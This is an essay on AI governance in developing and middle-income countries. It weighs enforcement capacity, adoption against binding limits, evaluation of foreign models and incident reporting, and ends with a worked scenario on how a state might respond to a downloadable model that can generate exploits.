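Other emerging economies have gone further than India with AI legislation. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would set up a single risk-based framework, and the bill then went to the lower house. Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that also sorts systems by risk, and it took effect in March 2026.

Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, doubt that rules of this kind will work in countries that lack the institutions to enforce them. Both used to be civil servants in Bangladesh, where a new national AI policy proposes seven regulatory bodies and mandatory impact assessments. They expect one of those bodies, the data authority, to start with about a dozen officials on loan from another department, most of whom have no background in machine learning. Ghana's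 2023 strategy promised a Responsible AI Office that does not exist. Rwanda's policy needs an estimated $76.5 million over five years, but the government had raised only $1.2 million by 2023. Even in the European Union, only eight of the 27 members had formally named their enforcement bodies when a deadline passed in August 2025.

These examples are mostly policies and strategies, though, not laws, and Rwanda's figure dates from the year it adopted its policy. The evidence shows that governments announce offices without funding them, which is discouraging, but it can't show what happens when such a country tries to enforce an AI law. Vietnam may provide a better test.

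A badly enforced law can still be useful. India's 1989 Rules took effect long before the state could enforce them in cotton fields, but they gave petitioners and judges a standard to hold officials to. This depends on courts that citizens can reach and that will rule against the government. Existing law can also work better than a new one. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) reports that Nigeria's competition and consumer protection agency fined Meta $220 million under local data protection law in July 2024. Nigeria had this leverage because Meta does business there. It has much less over a developer that only posts its model online.

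Chowdhury and Das want four things first, though they do not advise governments to wait. The four are government databases that can exchange data, one well-funded regulator with real authority, training for civil servants before their offices adopt AI, and a focus on two or three sectors.

### Adoption first or binding limits

The Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments and favours wide use of AI, argues that countries that make AI and countries that only use it have different interests in regulation. Developing countries other than China hold less than 10% of AI patents, and the institute expects them to get little of AI's projected economic gains. Copying the rules of countries that make AI could leave them further behind. The institute does not oppose regulation, and it says that doing nothing also has consequences. India's committee made a similar case, citing multilingual voice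 services that can reach people whom text-based software excludes.

In March 2024 India's IT ministry (MeitY) told technology companies to get government approval before launching new AI tools, then dropped the requirement after they objected. Dropping it was probably sensible, because the requirement would have created a queue like GEAC's for GM crops when the government had no safety institute to do the assessments.

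Gurumurthy and Chami deny that the spread of a technology is good in itself, citing what social media has done to young people. They want a general law that extends constitutional rights such as equality to AI, along with laws for particular sectors and new bodies to enforce them. In their view, Indian law does not deal with systems that profile or harm whole groups, such as women or caste communities. A voluntary code wouldn't help these groups much, because the people harmed have no bargaining power over the company and may never learn that a system has assessed them.

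Others want binding limits on the models themselves. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that developers notify their government before a very large training run and assess its risks. Later, regulators could require approval for such runs and block the release of models that failed independent tests. An international agency, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, would check that each country enforced these rules, and only countries it had certified could import the most advanced chips.

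Under this plan, safer models abroad would protect a country like India from attacks it has no power to prevent. Poorer states could also insist that the agency fulfil its duty to share access and benefits. But a state without a certified regime would lose access to the chips, and a poor state may be unable to build such a regime. The agency would also both promote and police AI, the combination that made DBT hard to trust on GM crops. The plan assumes training will stay expensive enough for regulators to concentrate on five to ten very large companies. Moonshot, a start-up whose downloadable model closely trails the best closed ones, already casts doubt on that assumption.

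A state that mostly uses other countries' models can consistently favour adoption at home and binding limits abroad, since the limits would fall on foreign developers. That position is harder to maintain once the state has its own developers. India is helping four start-ups build "sovereign" models, and limits on training would eventually apply to them too.

### What the rules cover and who judges the risk

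A government can base its rules on how a developer trained a model, what the model can do, or what people use it for. Rules based on training usually set a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Belfield explains that this approach is attractive because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, whereas a model's abilities become clear only afterwards. Only the country where the training happens has this advantage. Elsewhere, the model already exists by the time officials hear of it, so they might as well look at what it can do.

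Rules based on how a model is used suit most of the decisions a middle-income state faces, because the state can regulate the hospital or bank that uses the model. They don't cover a criminal who downloads a model and runs it at home. The state could also require extra steps for models with any of a short list of dangerous abilities, such as attacking computer networks, regardless of how they are used or were trained.

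India's committee gave MeitY responsibility for the "overall adoption and regulation of AI systems". Giving one ministry both jobs keeps scarce specialists together and makes one minister accountable to the public, but it also repeats the arrangement that damaged DBT. The conflict of interest could be sharper with AI, because officials may have to publish bad test results about companies that the state partly owns. The government covers up to a quarter of the start-ups' computing costs, with 60% of that support in equity, and the safety institute belongs to the same national programme, the IndiaAI Mission.

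A separate regulator would avoid this but would have to compete for the same few specialists. A cheaper option is to keep enforcement with the sector regulators and give the institute a budget from Parliament and the right to publish without the ministry's consent.

### Evidence from foreign developers

A state outside the US and EU can test every important model itself, rely on the developer's tests, or accept the results of foreign institutes. Its own tests are the most independent but also the slowest, and a model may be out of date before they finish. The developer's tests are quick and free, but the developer has a stake in the results. Foreign institutes fall between the two in speed and independence. They have more staff and often better access to models, but their governments may also want their own companies to succeed.

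An inexpensive first step is to ask each developer for whatever it has already given another government. A company can't easily call this a burden, and officials can learn something from a refusal. Companies have some reason to comply if ministries buy only from those that do.

Whether a country should accept a foreign test result depends on whether the result would be the same at home, as with the foreign studies of GM mustard. A model that can break into a common operating system in London can also do it in Lagos. But a British institute may never have checked whether the model gives safe medical advice in Telugu or refuses a dangerous request in Hausa, so a small team should spend its time on tests like these.

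Joint evaluations would spread the cost further. Vaishnaw has urged the countries with the top three or four AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. Those countries could move quickly, but the rest would be accepting tests they did not help design. Belfield counted ten countries and the EU in the international network of safety institutes in 2024, and India was not among them. Several middle-income states could instead share one set of tests in their own languages and each publish the results.

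### Publication and consultation

GM regulators had little reason to hide a feeding study, since nobody could use it to hurt people. Some reports on AI models could help attackers, such as one that describes exactly how a model broke into a power company's network. The regulator can still publish which tests it ran, how often the model succeeded, what the regulator decided and how the minority on its committee disagreed, and withhold the working attack until the operators have fixed the flaw. Openness and an answer to dissent, two of the five tests of a credible committee, do not require publishing the attack.

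One good proposal from India's committee was to let companies try out new systems in "regulatory sandboxes" with some legal immunity, but only if they publish what they tested, what safeguards they used and what risks they saw. Companies get the immunity in return for disclosure, so the state doesn't have to go through a court or an information commission to get the data afterwards.

Consulting people before there is a draft lets them change the question as well as the answer, though most people find it easier to respond to a definite proposal. Ramesh's meetings on Bt brinjal came too late for people to change the question. India's delayed paper could still do better if it asks about particular uses, because a farmer or a nurse may have no view on frontier models but a good deal to say about whether software should be able to stop a pension or order a medical test.

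### Suspensions, monitoring and court review

Suspending a use of AI, such as a welfare office's automatic checks on claimants, is more practical than suspending a model, which people can reach from abroad. A suspension with no end date protects people from a harm that is slow to appear, but nobody learns anything from the delay unless someone runs a study. An end date puts pressure on everyone, but it also lets the side that prefers the default outcome stall, which is the supplier if the suspension lapses automatically and the opponents if it continues. The order could therefore name the testers, their budget and the result that would lift the suspension, and extend the deadline for as long as the supplier withholds data. The suspension would then lapse on the end date unless the testers had published a reason to renew it.

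Nobody can find every fault in an AI system before release. Gurumurthy and Chami think that certifying a system once is "partial at best and dangerous at worst", because harms often appear only after people start using it. India's committee proposed a national database to which organisations could report AI incidents confidentially and without risking penalties. Companies will probably report more if they don't fear penalties, but those with the most to hide can still stay silent. Hospitals, banks and electricity companies could be required to report serious incidents, while reporting stayed voluntary for everyone else. Either way, certain reports should oblige a named official to act, because otherwise they will do as little good as the early findings of resistant bollworms did.

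Eventually a petitioner will ask a court to stop or force a decision about AI. A regulator can rely on judges to defer to experts, as Justice Karol largely did in the GM mustard case, or it can record its evidence, the options it rejected and its reasons as it goes along. Keeping this record takes staff time, which is scarce. In an emergency, the regulator could act on a one-page statement of reasons and publish the rest within a month. If India's regulator had written a few paragraphs in 2022 about the missing bee studies, its approval of GM mustard would have been easier to defend.

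| Task | How failure would show |
|---|---|
| Define what the rules cover | Two systems that do the same damage face different rules |
| Separate the promoter from the judge | The institute never publishes a bad result about a model that the state has funded |
| Get evidence from developers | The file arrives after the developer has replaced the model |
| Publish data and dissent | Outsiders see the tests only after suing for them |
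| Consult early | The answers could change only a yes or a no |
| Put an end date on a suspension | The date passes and nobody has run the study |
| Monitor use | Reports pile up with no change in the rules, or a big user of AI never reports anything |
| Give courts a record | Judges first hear the reasons from the government's lawyers |

### Thirty days, ten evaluators and a downloadable model

Suppose a foreign company releases a model that anyone can download. Within days, testers abroad report that it can turn published security fixes into working attacks on systems that haven't installed them, for about $100 per attack. That is about a tenth of the cost in Epoch AI's test of GLM 5.3, so the scenario is plausible. A middle-income state gives its ten evaluators 30 days to respond. The developer has no office or customers in that state and doesn't answer its letters.

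Blocking the download is probably the least useful response, though it is the obvious one. If 5% of the people who might attack the country's systems live there, and a block stops half of them, attacks fall by 2.5%. The block also stops local companies from using the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

Installing the fixes does far more. Suppose hospitals, banks, electricity companies and government offices have 1,000 vulnerable systems and normally fix 10% of the remaining ones each week. After four weeks, 656 are still vulnerable (1,000 × 0.9⁴). If the evaluators and sector regulators can raise the rate to 30% a week, 240 are left (1,000 × 0.7⁴), or 63% fewer.

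Ten people have about 210 working days between them in a month, and they might divide them like this:

| Work | Days |
|---|---|
| Find exposed systems and press the operators to fix them | 90 |
| Take incident reports and warn other operators | 40 |
| Test the model on software used only in that country, and in local languages | 30 |
| Write rules for government purchases and domestic hosting | 20 |
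| Work with other states' institutes | 20 |
| Write and publish the reasons for each decision | 10 |

Foreign testers won't have tried the model on the national tax website, but they have already shown that it is dangerous. The state would act the same way whether the model succeeds in 40% or 60% of attempts, so only a seventh of the time goes on testing it.

The state has most power over *critical infrastructure*, because it owns or licenses much of it. India would start with an advantage because it already has CERT-In and a national centre for protecting critical information systems, as well as banking, securities and insurance regulators that already enforce cybersecurity rules (PIB, *India AI Governance Guidelines*, 2026). A state without such bodies would spend the first week working out whom to contact. Operators that can't install a fix in time could disconnect the system or go back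 to manual control for a few weeks.

The government also controls *public procurement*. It can bar its offices and suppliers from connecting the model to live systems while letting a security team run it on an isolated copy of the network to look for flaws.

Regulating *domestic hosting* is a partial control that works better for larger models. Few people own the computers needed to run a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the state can require local data centres to identify customers who rent that much computing power and to cut off those who launch attacks. The Indian state also offers researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 subsidised AI chips, and can set the terms of their use. These rules would not cover data centres in other countries or models small enough to run on a laptop.

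For *incident reporting*, India already has a 2022 rule requiring organisations to report cyber incidents to CERT-In within six hours. These reports are useful when the information reaches others at risk. If a bank reports an attack on Monday, the other banks need to know by Tuesday which flaw the attacker used, but not necessarily which bank was attacked.

*Joint action* gives states some of the power over the developer that they lack alone. They still can't recall the model, but if 20 states write together and say their ministries won't buy from the company until it replies, they might get the company's own test results, help for defenders and a delay before it releases the weights of its next model. They could also divide the testing by language and share lists of exposed software.

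On day 30 the ministry should publish its orders, stating when they expire, perhaps after 90 days, and what test results would justify renewing them. A petitioner who thinks the state did too little, or a start-up that has lost access to rented chips, can then challenge a specific decision.

Supporters of adoption would argue that the damage depended on old software, not on whether the state had approved the model, and that a country whose engineers already used such models every day would have found its weak points sooner. Supporters of binding limits would answer that the ten evaluators spent a month cleaning up after someone else's decision, and that only a test before release, in the developer's own country, could have prevented the damage. Both arguments seem right to me but incomplete, and a state in this position has reason both to train its engineers and to lobby the developer's government.

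Another company could release a similar model two months later, so the hosting and purchasing rules should apply to any model that reaches the same score on the attack tests. Evaluators then wouldn't have to start over for each new model.
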